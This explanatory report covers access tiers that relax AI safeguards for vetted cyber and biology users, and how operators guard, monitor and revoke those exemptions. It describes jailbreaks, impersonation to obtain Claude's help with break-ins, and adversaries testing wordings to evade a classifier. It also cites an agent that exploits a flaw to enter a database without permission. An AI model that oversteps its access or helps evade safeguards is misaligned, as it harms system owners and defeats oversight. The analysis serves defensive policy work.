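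Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Registry evidence is harder to forge, but a skilled criminal could still earn a CVE credit by reporting a real but minor flaw.

In-house and government red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is a general promise about future tests, so it can't prove that the owner agreed to any particular one.

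An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has permission to test critical systems and must list the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Operating a power grid isn't enough, because defending the grid seldom requires this tier. Anthropic and the US government review every application in depth. Members of Project Glasswing move into the tier without new approval for current models, so these early partners keep an advantage over later applicants.

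The user limits reduce the number of accounts an adversary could steal or corrupt. If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 22% in a group of 25, 53% in a group of 75 and 99% in a group of 500. In Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, every administrator counts towards the limit. An organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces, the separate areas for its projects, until it's back under the limit.

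Some activities remain forbidden in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request whose sender states a malicious purpose.

The last rule catches only careless adversaries. The others can stop a holder who hides a bad motive, as long as the classifier recognises the activity.

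### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's current programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply for it. The effect of each tier depends on the model.

| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
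| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue therefore becomes less useful as new models arrive. An independent researcher with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Sol. Two people with Blue can also get different treatment from GPT-6 Astra if only one works for an organisation with Red. This limits the most capable models to better-vetted organisations, but it's hard for users to predict what treatment they'll get.

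Approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects and the user then turns it on for the request. In the Codex app, the user does this with a switch that is off by default. A program that uses the API includes the tier's name in each request.

This arrangement keeps the exemption narrow. A tester who spends the morning writing reports and an hour writing exploits needs the exemption only for that hour. The switch offers little protection against a thief who has taken over the tester's account, because the thief can use it too.

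Anthropic attaches access to an account, role or workspace instead. On Team plans, which are subscriptions for small organisations, every user gets access automatically. If a firm with five security staff and 35 other employees joins on this plan, all 40 get relaxed safeguards. The other 35 gain almost nothing, while the number of accounts worth stealing rises eightfold. The firm could avoid this by choosing a plan that lets it assign access by role.

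| | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tier for individuals | Defense Access | Blue |
| Newest general or Mythos models for individuals | Relaxed safeguards on Mythos 5.2 | Standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 |
| Limit on users | 75 or 25 in the upper tiers | Users an administrator selects |
| How access starts | Automatically or by administrator, depending on the plan | By administrator, then for each request |
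| Separately trained security models | No | Yes, with Red |
| Serving clients | Separate approval for each service or product | Through a separate partner programme |

The rule about clients matters to penetration testers, most of whom work on other companies' systems. A firm with Red Team Access can at first use it only for its own security. To test a client's network, it needs further approval for a "managed service", in which its staff operate Claude and the client receives only the finished results. Products that let customers prompt the model directly can't yet get approval, because they could extend one firm's exemption to thousands of strangers.

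### Following one request through a tier

Suppose a tester on a bank's red team wants an exploit for a flaw in the bank's web server, to check that a patch works. The bank has Red Team Access and uses Claude Console.

1. The tester signs in with a company account on a device the bank controls.
2. The tester opens the workspace to which the bank's administrator has assigned Red Team Access. In the bank's ordinary workspace, the request would meet the standard safeguards.
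3. The workspace's access is active only if it meets the security requirements and the bank has no more than 75 approved users.
4. The tester selects Claude Opus 5.5. Access covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable.
5. The classifier assesses the request under the safeguards for that tier. Exploit development is allowed, so the request should pass. An attack on the network that transfers money between banks should not, because that requires Specialized Access.
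6. Claude writes the exploit, unless its own training leads it to refuse.

The tester may still be wrongly blocked at step 5 or wrongly refused at step 6. A wrongful approval is harder to notice. None of these steps verifies that the server belongs to the bank, so a dishonest employee could describe a competitor's server as the bank's own and pass every check.

In Codex, the tester would sign in to the workspace OpenAI had approved and turn on Daybreak before sending the request. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the bank would need Red. If the bank had only Blue, or if the tester forgot to turn on Daybreak, the standard safeguards would apply.

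### Access for biologists

Anthropic's programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards for holders of a security credential, so they get no extra help with biology. This separation is sensible because a trustworthy penetration tester has no more need for virology than anyone else, and a thief who steals the tester's account gets only one kind of exemption.

Biologists need their own programme because much legitimate research starts with something dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when they learned at launch that Fable 5 would pass such questions to an older model.

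Anthropic slowly widened access for biologists. In July 2026 it told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. In August it said that researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus models. In September it announced that it had set up an access programme with the US government for Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities and expected to open enrolment soon. Life scientists can now apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

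OpenAI has separate access routes for its general models and its specialist model. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the proposed research must fit the organisation's mission. Research on viral proteins would fit a vaccine laboratory's mission but not an advertising agency's.

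The organisation must also have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. It has to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. These conditions deal with rogue employees, whom an identity check can't detect. But they depend heavily on the organisation's honesty, and a front company could falsely claim to meet them all. OpenAI can ask for further documents, which makes false answers riskier.

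The specialist model is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions for access: the research must have a clear public benefit, the organisation must have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and only approved users may have access, within a secure system. Only business customers in the United States could apply in April, but OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI also runs Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for vetted developers to use the model to build defences against epidemics and biological attacks.

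Both OpenAI routes require an organisation, so an independent biologist has no equivalent of Daybreak Blue. This is stricter than in security, but one missed case of misuse could also do far more harm in biology. At an institution, colleagues, safety committees and managers might notice something wrong.

### Relaxing a classifier or training another model

Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which is available to the public, and Mythos 5.2, which is available only to verified users, are the same underlying model, with relaxed classifiers for the verified users. This lets the company train and maintain one model instead of two, and restore the normal safeguards immediately if a user misbehaves.

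The safeguards have little effect on most scientific work. On a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap would probably be much larger on a benchmark of only virology tasks.

This method leaves the dangerous knowledge in the public model. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, can use that knowledge without a credential.

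A company can instead give trusted users a differently trained model, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind and its Cyber models. Training can change what the model itself refuses, which a classifier can't, and may also improve the model's skills. GPT-Rosalind outperformed OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of biology research skills, so the specialist training didn't help on every task.

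Each extra model also costs money to train, test and replace. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027, so its users will have to move to another model. A separate model doesn't necessarily make the public one safer either, since OpenAI didn't aim to make GPT-5.5-Cyber much more skilled than the public GPT-5.5.

### Removable capability modules

Developers can keep a model from learning virology by leaving virology texts out of its training data, which is called data filtering. A jailbreak then has no virology knowledge to extract. But developers would need separate models for virologists, security workers, and other groups, and training each one is very expensive.

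*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to get several such models from one training run. The method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology texts, the virology module always learns from them, but the shared part learns from them only sometimes, so knowledge specific to virology collects in the module. On ordinary texts, training sometimes switches on a module at random so that the shared part learns to work with or without it. The operator can later switch the virology module on for approved biologists and off for everyone else.

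The researchers measured each model with a "compute ratio", which compares it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means the model predicts virology texts as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for the subjects a user may access and 0 for the rest.

The first test used a collection of children's stories and a model with 26 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Four of the 48 story topics counted as sensitive. GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and filtering averaged 0.96. In one case, GRAM scored 0.61 on a topic it was meant to lose, and filtering scored 0.65.

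The next test used models with 800 million parameters and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM closely matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training each model on about half a million tokens, or pieces of text, from the missing subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. A rival method that tries to erase knowledge after training did much worse, because the extra training restored most of what it had erased.

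GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed half the labels that identify each text's subject. Its average ratio for unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This advantage is useful because no developer could label every virology text on the internet. The modules also worked in combination, so an operator with four modules could offer 16 different sets of capabilities from one model.

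Finally, the team trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In larger models, both methods removed unwanted subjects more thoroughly and still preserved the rest. But the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once, and one of GRAM's results at 5 billion parameters didn't fit the trend, which they suspect was due to their training settings.

These results are promising but far from a working access tier. A ratio of 0.6 could still leave a model with a lot of knowledge. The experiments measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could plan an experiment or write an exploit, and they didn't cover the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. An adversary who retrained the model on more data could also recover more of the missing knowledge. This is mainly a problem if anyone can download the model, since a company that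 runs its own model can stop users from retraining it.

Even if a module separated subjects perfectly, people could still use it with bad intentions, so the operator would have to decide who gets it and monitor how they use it. Cybersecurity may also be hard to separate from ordinary programming, because programming well includes recognising flaws in code.

### Who the tiers leave out

Access tiers favour organisations that already have money, staff and a reputation. Even a skilled independent researcher can't get Red Team Access or apply directly for Daybreak Red. A volunteer who maintains free software has to buy a plan before applying to Anthropic. The price of using a model may not be the main obstacle. Mythos 5.2 can read five million tokens of code and write half a million tokens of findings for about $60, though an agent that rereads the code many times will cost more. A small hospital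 may need help more than a large bank does, but it may have nobody to complete the application or set up the security controls.

Foreign defenders face further obstacles. In deciding whether to admit an organisation, Anthropic considers its country's laws and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that an honest security firm could be refused because of its government's conduct, and that the US government has a say in which foreign companies get the highest tier.

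A company that controls such access becomes a gatekeeper for the security industry. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's published rules don't provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company. Both companies also sell their own security tools, so they may be deciding whether a competitor can use their best models. There is no evidence that either has abused this position, but a rejected competitor would have trouble knowing whether the company was being cautious or protecting its own business.

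The companies reply that they are widening access as quickly as they safely can. Anthropic argues that starting with a small group gives defenders time to fix important software before attackers get similar models. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, many people without access benefit too. Glasswing's June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries. According to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. But the admission of such large institutions is little evidence that a small company in a poorer country could get in. Neither company's programme page gives the number of applicants approved or rejected, which would help outsiders judge how open access is.

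Excluding defenders is most harmful when attackers can soon get the same capability elsewhere. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong cyber skills would soon be widely available, including some that anyone could download. If attackers get a comparable model in six months, a defender who waits two weeks for approval loses about 8% of that head start, and one who is never approved loses all of it. Strict admission is easier to justify for a capability that will remain rare for years.

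OpenAI has also committed $10 million in credits to defensive security work, and Anthropic later committed $35 million to protecting open-source software. Credits reduce the cost of using a model, but they don't help applicants who are excluded by the access rules.

Developers can also give people a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets an adversary steer the model towards harmful work. Customers of its Claude Security tool can have a Mythos model scan their own code and suggest repairs, but can't ask it for an exploit. Other security companies are building similar products, which could protect a hospital that would never qualify for a higher tier. This approach is much less useful to an independent penetration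 tester, who needs the exploit.

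## Protecting credentials from theft, lending and false claims

Once an operator has approved someone, it has to stop everyone else from using the approval. That takes three checks, made at different times:

1. Is the applicant who they say they are? The operator checks this at admission.
2. Is the person signing in the one it approved? It checks this at each sign-in.
3. Does this request fall within the approval? It checks this for every request.

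Any of them can fail while the others work. An impostor may use a forged passport to get an account and then keep it secure. A properly vetted tester may have a password stolen. A tester who signs in correctly may request an attack on a network whose owner never agreed to one. A claim typed into a prompt is not a credential, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had got Claude's help with break-ins by posing as a security firm's staff.

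### Levels for identity and sign-in

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three levels for the first check and three for the second. The sign-in levels depend on factors, which can be something the holder knows (such as a password), something the holder has (such as a phone), or a physical trait (such as a fingerprint).

| Level | Identity check at admission | Sign-in check |
|---|---|---|
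| 1 | The claimed person exists, and some evidence links the applicant to that person | One factor, such as a password |
| 2 | More evidence, and stricter checks that it belongs to the applicant | Two factors, with a phishing-resistant option |
| 3 | A trained agent meets the applicant in person and records a physical trait | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant key that software can't copy |

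An operator can choose the identity-check level and the sign-in level separately. NIST allows pseudonymous accounts at every sign-in level, so an anonymous account with a long, clean record could skip the identity check and still use level 3 sign-in. The operator wouldn't know who owned the account, but a thief would find it very hard to take over.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's document checks on individuals most resemble level 2. A check made entirely online can't reach level 3, which requires a meeting.

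Leaks of real documents make online identity checks less reliable. In September 2026 the news site Techdirt described a breach at an identity-verification company that exposed 153 million scans of driving licences. A scan of a genuine licence helps an impostor pass any check that looks only at documents. Each new check also puts honest applicants at risk by creating another copy of their documents that could be stolen.

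NIST has no levels for the third check because its identity guidelines don't cover decisions about who is suitable for a service, so operators have to design this check themselves. For tests of public websites, they could borrow a method from certificate authorities and ask the site's owner to publish a random code to show consent. That would work for a test that the AI model runs itself, but it wouldn't stop a tester from taking exploit code written for one server and using it on another.

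### Why a passkey resists phishing and an API key doesn't

Phishing tricks people into signing in on a fake website. Anyone who has a stolen password can use it repeatedly. A one-time code from a phone expires quickly, but if someone types it into a fake site, the site's operator can use it on the real one before it expires. NIST therefore doesn't count such codes as phishing-resistant.

A passkey replaces the typed secret with a digital signature. With a passkey on a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, it works like this:

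1. When the holder registers with a website, the device creates a private key and a matching public key for that site's address. It sends the site the public key and keeps the private one.
2. At each sign-in, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser passes the site's address to the device, which signs the number with the private key for that address.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

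A fake site has a different address, so the device has no private key for it and nothing to send, even if the holder is fooled. A thief can't reuse a recorded sign-in either, because the random number changes each time.

Passkeys can also be stored on a phone or in a password manager that copies them between devices. These passkeys resist phishing just as well, but a thief who gets into the copying service may get them. A physical key never releases its private key, even to the computer it's plugged into. Many physical keys also require a touch for each sign-in, which makes it harder for malicious software to use the key unnoticed.

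A program running unattended has nobody to touch a physical security key, so it usually identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters that it sends with every request. Anyone who copies the string can use it from anywhere. An approved firm might protect its staff accounts with physical keys, but a thief who finds an API key in an old file could still use the firm's exemption.

Browsers have a similar weakness after sign-in. The website gives the browser a session token so the holder doesn't have to sign in again for each page. Malware can steal the token, which lets the thief use the session without the password or passkey. Shorter sessions limit the damage, as shorter lifetimes do for certificates. NIST recommends that sessions last no more than 30 days at level 1 and 24 hours at level 2.

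### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI tightened its sign-in rules for approved individuals during 2026. It first told those with access to its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security by June 1, but a passkey stored in software was still enough. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives September 1 as the start of a stricter rule requiring a passkey on a physical device. OpenAI's current help page gives existing individual users until October 1.

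Those users need two secure ways to sign in, including at least one approved physical key. When a holder registers a key, OpenAI checks a signed statement from the device identifying its model. A holder who turns off the security setting or removes the only physical key can lose Daybreak approval and must re-verify their identity to regain it. The exemption therefore depends on the account staying secure as well as on the original identity check. But holders can keep other passkeys, so an account may be only as secure as its least protected passkey.

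OpenAI has also blocked the method used by the 2020 Twitter intruders, who talked employees into helping them. While the setting is on, OpenAI's support staff can't reset a password or add a way to sign in. A holder who loses every sign-in method must use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. A holder who has also lost the recovery keys may never get the account back. This is harsh on an honest researcher, but a thief could also use any exception made for convincing callers.

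OpenAI said in its original announcement that organisations could instead confirm that their company sign-in resists phishing. Programs get the exemption only if they use an API key from a project with Daybreak enabled. GPT-6 Cyber also requires requests to come from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved for the organisation. This check would stop a thief who copied a key and used it elsewhere, but not an intruder inside the organisation's network.

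Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to confirm that they use at least two sign-in factors and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, sign-in must also resist phishing, and long-lived API keys will no longer be allowed. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's computing platform verifies a program's identity and the program receives a temporary credential.

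Banning long-lived keys helps much more than replacing them weekly, because a thief has three and a half days on average to use a stolen seven-day key. A program could send more than 22 malicious requests, the break-even point in the earlier example, within a minute.

Both companies rely partly on organisations' own statements, which may be honestly wrong if one team completes the form and another manages the keys.

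Strong sign-in can't correct a mistaken approval, because a physical key protects an impostor's access as well as anyone else's. OpenAI disclosed on its help page that a technical fault had affected its verification process for Daybreak Blue. It corrected the fault, removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised for what it called its own error, and asked those users to apply again under the current rules, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI didn't explain the fault or say how many accounts it affected. The notice doesn't show that any impostor gained access, and the affected users may all have been honest.

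### Access to Mythos Preview through a vendor

In April 2026, people outside Project Glasswing reportedly used its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the project and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

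Bloomberg also reported that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group reportedly combined the contractor's access with information from an earlier leak at another company, and guessed where the model was.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. In these statements, Anthropic didn't confirm how the group got in, how many people used the model or what they asked it to do.

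The claim that the group did no harm also rests on Bloomberg's reporting. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats that the group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Without offering evidence, David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random forum had got in, China must have too. One leak through a contractor doesn't show that a foreign government also got in.

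If Bloomberg's account is right, the group never applied to be a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic's vetting of partners didn't fail, and stronger sign-in for them wouldn't have helped. The weakness was in the vendor's environment, where a contractor's genuine access apparently extended to a model the contractor wasn't approved to use, which means the third check was missing or didn't work.

An operator can prevent this by checking, for every request, that the account is approved for that model. Knowing the model's location should then be useless without an approved account. The operator also has to apply this check to its vendors and its own test systems, because an outsider needs only one unprotected route. Lindner also argued, more plausibly than in the point about China, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that each additional person made a leak more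 likely.

### Emergency requests from hacked police accounts

Technology companies have learned from false police requests that a genuine police or government email address is weak evidence that a request is legitimate. In the United States, police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a customer's data from a company. In an emergency, an investigator can instead request the data immediately by stating that someone may be hurt or killed. According to Krebs on Security (2024), these requests largely bypass official review and need no court documents. The emergency request is therefore an exemption from court review, and the credential is often just an email address at a police or government domain.

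Criminals exploit this exemption by taking over real police accounts. In 2021 and 2022, hackers linked to the group Lapsus$ used such accounts and forged emergency requests to get data from Apple, Meta and Discord. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Bloomberg's finding that criminals used data from false requests to break into victims' accounts and extort women and minors.

On November 4, 2024, the FBI warned companies in *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* that criminals were increasingly advertising stolen US and foreign government email accounts for use in such requests. It also described a case in which a criminal sent PayPal a false request about a child-trafficking investigation, with a case number and a legal code, and PayPal refused it.

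Refusing is difficult because a real request may save a life. Verizon received more than 127,000 police demands in the second half of 2023, including over 36,000 emergency requests, and provided records for about 90% of all these demands. That rate suggests that a false request has a good chance of succeeding if it looks normal, although it doesn't show how many false requests succeeded.

Verizon also failed in a much simpler case. 404 Media reported that Verizon gave a woman's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who had posed as a police officer and written from a ProtonMail account, which anyone can open. He later drove, armed with a knife, to where he thought she lived. A rule that accepted only government email addresses would have stopped this request.

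Such a rule wouldn't have prevented the fraud at Revolut, a British financial company with more than 80 million customers. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reports that Revolut gave customer data to fraudsters who wrote from a genuine government agency's domain. The fraudsters seem to have targeted wealthy people, many in the cryptocurrency business. The data included bank statements, passport copies and identity-check selfies. Criminals could try to use the passports and selfies to pass identity checks elsewhere, so one company's failure can make another's admission checks less reliable. Revolut said that only a limited number of customers were affected, and that it had blocked the address and alerted the agency and regulators.

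In all these cases, the relying system needed to check more than whether the address was real. Kodex, a company that screens police requests for technology firms, recommends checking separately that the agency exists, that the investigator is who they claim to be, and that the request fits the agency's usual pattern. An AI company needs nearly the same checks, and a government address helps mainly with the first.

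Kodex told Krebs on Security that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in 12 months, and that 485 (about 30%) failed a second round of checks. It suspended nearly 4,000 police users in the same period. Some of the failed requests may have come from real officers who made mistakes, and Kodex profits from concern about fraud. But even if only a third of the failures were fraudulent, about one in ten emergency requests would have been fraudulent.

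Criminals responded by targeting Kodex itself. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* describes screenshots, taken from a compromised Kodex account, of a page for sending requests to Meta, LinkedIn, Discord and others. In September 2025, Google confirmed that criminals had opened an account in its own portal for police requests. TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal* reports that the criminals got no user data.

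A portal is still safer than email, because its operator can require strong sign-in and suspend a bad account everywhere at once. But a portal also makes each account more valuable to a thief, since one login can reach many companies. Kodex gives a better rating to users with a long record of valid requests. This is reasonable, but anyone who takes over such an account also gets its good rating. Kodex's founder, Matt Donahue, warns that impostors can also build trust from their own accounts. They might first ask a bank to freeze an account, which reveals nothing, and return weeks later to ask for the money.

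The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority it supposedly came from. Contacting the authority matters more, because a reply to a hacked address reaches the hacker. The company should call the police force on a number it has found independently. A call takes minutes, so it is practical even in a real emergency, when a court order might take too long.

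AI companies may face similar pressure from a firm that asks for looser safeguards during an attack. They too can call the firm back on a number they have checked independently, and offer low-risk help, such as reading logs, while they wait for an answer.

### Stolen and resold AI accounts

A market already exists for stolen and fraudulent access to AI models. The best evidence comes from Okta, which sells sign-in and identity products and so benefits from alarm about account theft. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports what Okta measured and what the sellers advertise. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* gives more detail on prices.

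| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI services, and dozens of working API keys, from 5,871 infected computers | Okta's analysis of stolen data that criminals posted in August 2026 |
| Nearly 900 active users of one service reselling Claude | Data the service exposed by mistake |
| Over 105,000 attempts in a month to open accounts at an AI video company, from 251 internet addresses | Okta's own records |
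| Access at 5–15% of the official price | The reseller's claim |
| Unlimited use at a discount | Another seller's claim |

Thieves could have used the stolen tokens to enter many accounts, but the tokens don't show how many they entered or sold. The reseller with 900 users apparently got most of its access by opening accounts to collect free credits, not by using stolen tokens. Many buyers may simply want cheap access, or live in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models.

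Neither Kirk nor ITPro documents the sale or misuse of an account approved for looser cyber or biology safeguards. Because both describe ordinary accounts, this absence is only weak evidence that nobody is selling approved ones.

Theft of an approved account could also be harder to notice. Kirk mentions a software architect who discovered that an account had been stolen because of a $25,000 bill. A reseller has to send huge numbers of requests to make money, which shows up in the bill, but someone who wants one piece of exploit code might add only a few cents.

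Prices for police accounts give a rough idea of what a credential for an exemption might cost. Krebs on Security reported that one seller asked $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful emergency request. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access*, found a seller asking $1,000 for a US police email account and $2,000 for access to Kodex. These are asking prices from criminals, who may be lying about what they have. But if approved AI accounts sold for similar amounts, they would cost much less than the $9,000 that an exemption added to the value of each attempt in the earlier example.

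Okta recommends passkeys for new accounts and has not yet seen one used in the sign-up fraud it tracks. It also advises customers to limit spending on API keys and restrict the keys' use to known internet addresses. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how to limit an approval to chosen workspaces. This also reduces the damage from theft, because a key stolen from a workspace without the approval, such as the marketing department's, gives a thief no extra help with exploits.

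### Lending by willing holders

None of these measures does much about a holder who shares access on purpose. NIST designed its sign-in levels to prevent theft, and warns that few technical controls can detect or stop willing sharing. A holder can hand a physical key to a friend, or sign in and let the friend use the computer, so Okta's description of passkeys as impossible to share is too strong.

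A physical key makes lending less convenient because only one person can hold it at a time, whereas a password can go to 50 people in one message. If the operator also knows the holder's real name, the holder risks losing access for whatever the borrower does. That risk should deter a tester who wants to do a colleague a favour, but perhaps not one whom a criminal is paying well.

Much lending happens because the approved person is on holiday and the work can't wait. An organisation can reduce it by giving each security worker a separate login and approving a stand-in in advance. Each program also needs its own API key. If five programs share a key and one starts sending requests for ransomware, the operator can't tell which one to stop, and revoking the key cuts off all five.

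## Monitoring exempt users and withdrawing trust

Sign-in checks can't reveal that an approved tester has started selling exploits or that the tester's employer has a new owner, so the operator has to monitor what exempt users do. The exemption only needs to stop the classifier from blocking their requests, so the operator can still score every request.

### Silent classification

Consider a holder who sends 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. With the classifier off, the operator might have people review a random 5% of requests. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harm they see, they have a 4% chance of catching any particular harmful request. Their chance of catching at least one of the 20 is

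1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 56%

The reviewers read about 50 requests and are only slightly more likely than not to notice anything. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 174.

The operator can instead run the classifier on all 1,000 requests and record its results without blocking anything. If it catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, it produces about 18 true flags and 20 false ones. Reviewers then read those 38 requests and recognise about 14 of the 18 harmful ones, whereas in the random sample they would recognise fewer than one on average.

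A 2% false-positive rate is optimistic for the people who most need exemptions. At the 12.2% rate that Campbell and colleagues found among student defenders, the classifier would produce about 120 false flags alongside the 18 true ones. A second, more accurate classifier could sort these flags before anyone reads them.

A larger problem is that the estimate of 18 true flags is an average, and some adversaries may trigger none. If the classifier's misses were independent, it would almost never miss all 20 harmful requests. But one adversary's requests tend to resemble each other, so a disguise that works once will probably work again. Suppose nine adversaries in ten use methods that the classifier always recognises, and the tenth uses one that it never recognises. The classifier still catches 90% of harmful requests on average, but it misses every request from the tenth adversary. An adversary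 can look for such a method by trying different wordings on an ordinary account, where blocks are visible, and then use the successful ones on the exempt account.

The operator should therefore keep reviewing a random sample as well. If reviewers miss one request in five at random, a 5% sample would still expose the tenth adversary about 56% of the time. But reviewers can also make the same mistake repeatedly. If they never recognise one method in five, the figure falls to 51%.

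Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program combines automated monitoring with human review of the flags, which it requires by default. A silent flag usually arrives after the user has the answer, so monitoring works best against misuse that takes many requests. The operator should still block requests where a single answer could do great harm.

### Signs of theft or a change of purpose

Some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone, so the operator also needs to compare each holder's overall activity with the use it approved. OpenAI ties Daybreak approval to a named organisation, workspace and API project, and forbids holders from reselling access or using it to serve customers. A bank approved for internal testing has little reason to ask about the servers of 30 unrelated companies. If its project sends such requests, someone may be reselling the bank's access.

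A sudden rise in volume may mean that a thief has copied an API key, or only that the holder has started using an agent. A sign-in from a new country may be a theft or a business trip. Such signals are weak on their own. Suppose 10 of 2,000 accounts are stolen, and in a given month 80% of the stolen accounts and 5% of the honest ones show a new location. Alerts based on location alone would flag 8 stolen accounts and about 100 honest ones. If half of the stolen accounts and 2% of the honest ones also change the subject of their requests, and the two signals are independent, about four stolen accounts and two honest ones show both. Requiring both signals gives the operator far fewer alerts to investigate, but misses about six thefts. The signals may not be independent, since a tester who visits a new client changes both location and subject.

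A change of ownership may not be visible in the requests. The operator should check company registers, as Mozilla did with WoSign, and treat a new administrator or payment account as a reason to investigate.

An honest holder's AI agent can also go beyond its instructions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database without permission. In that case, the operator should stop the agent before considering whether to punish the holder.

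### Clean Master: a trusted browser extension that turned malicious

A holder can also behave well for years and then change. Clean Master, an extension that cleared a web browser's stored files, had more than 200,000 installs and held "Featured" and "Verified" status, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025).

Clean Master and four other browser extensions, with about 300,000 users in total, behaved normally for years, in some cases since 2018. In mid-2024, an update made them download new code every hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that the malware logged users' browsing histories and sent them out.

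The security company Koi exposed the operation about a year and a half after the update. It blamed a group it calls ShadyPanda, whose extensions had reached 4.3 million users in all. On December 1, 2025, at least five extensions with four million users were still recording every web address, search and mouse click, according to Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware*.

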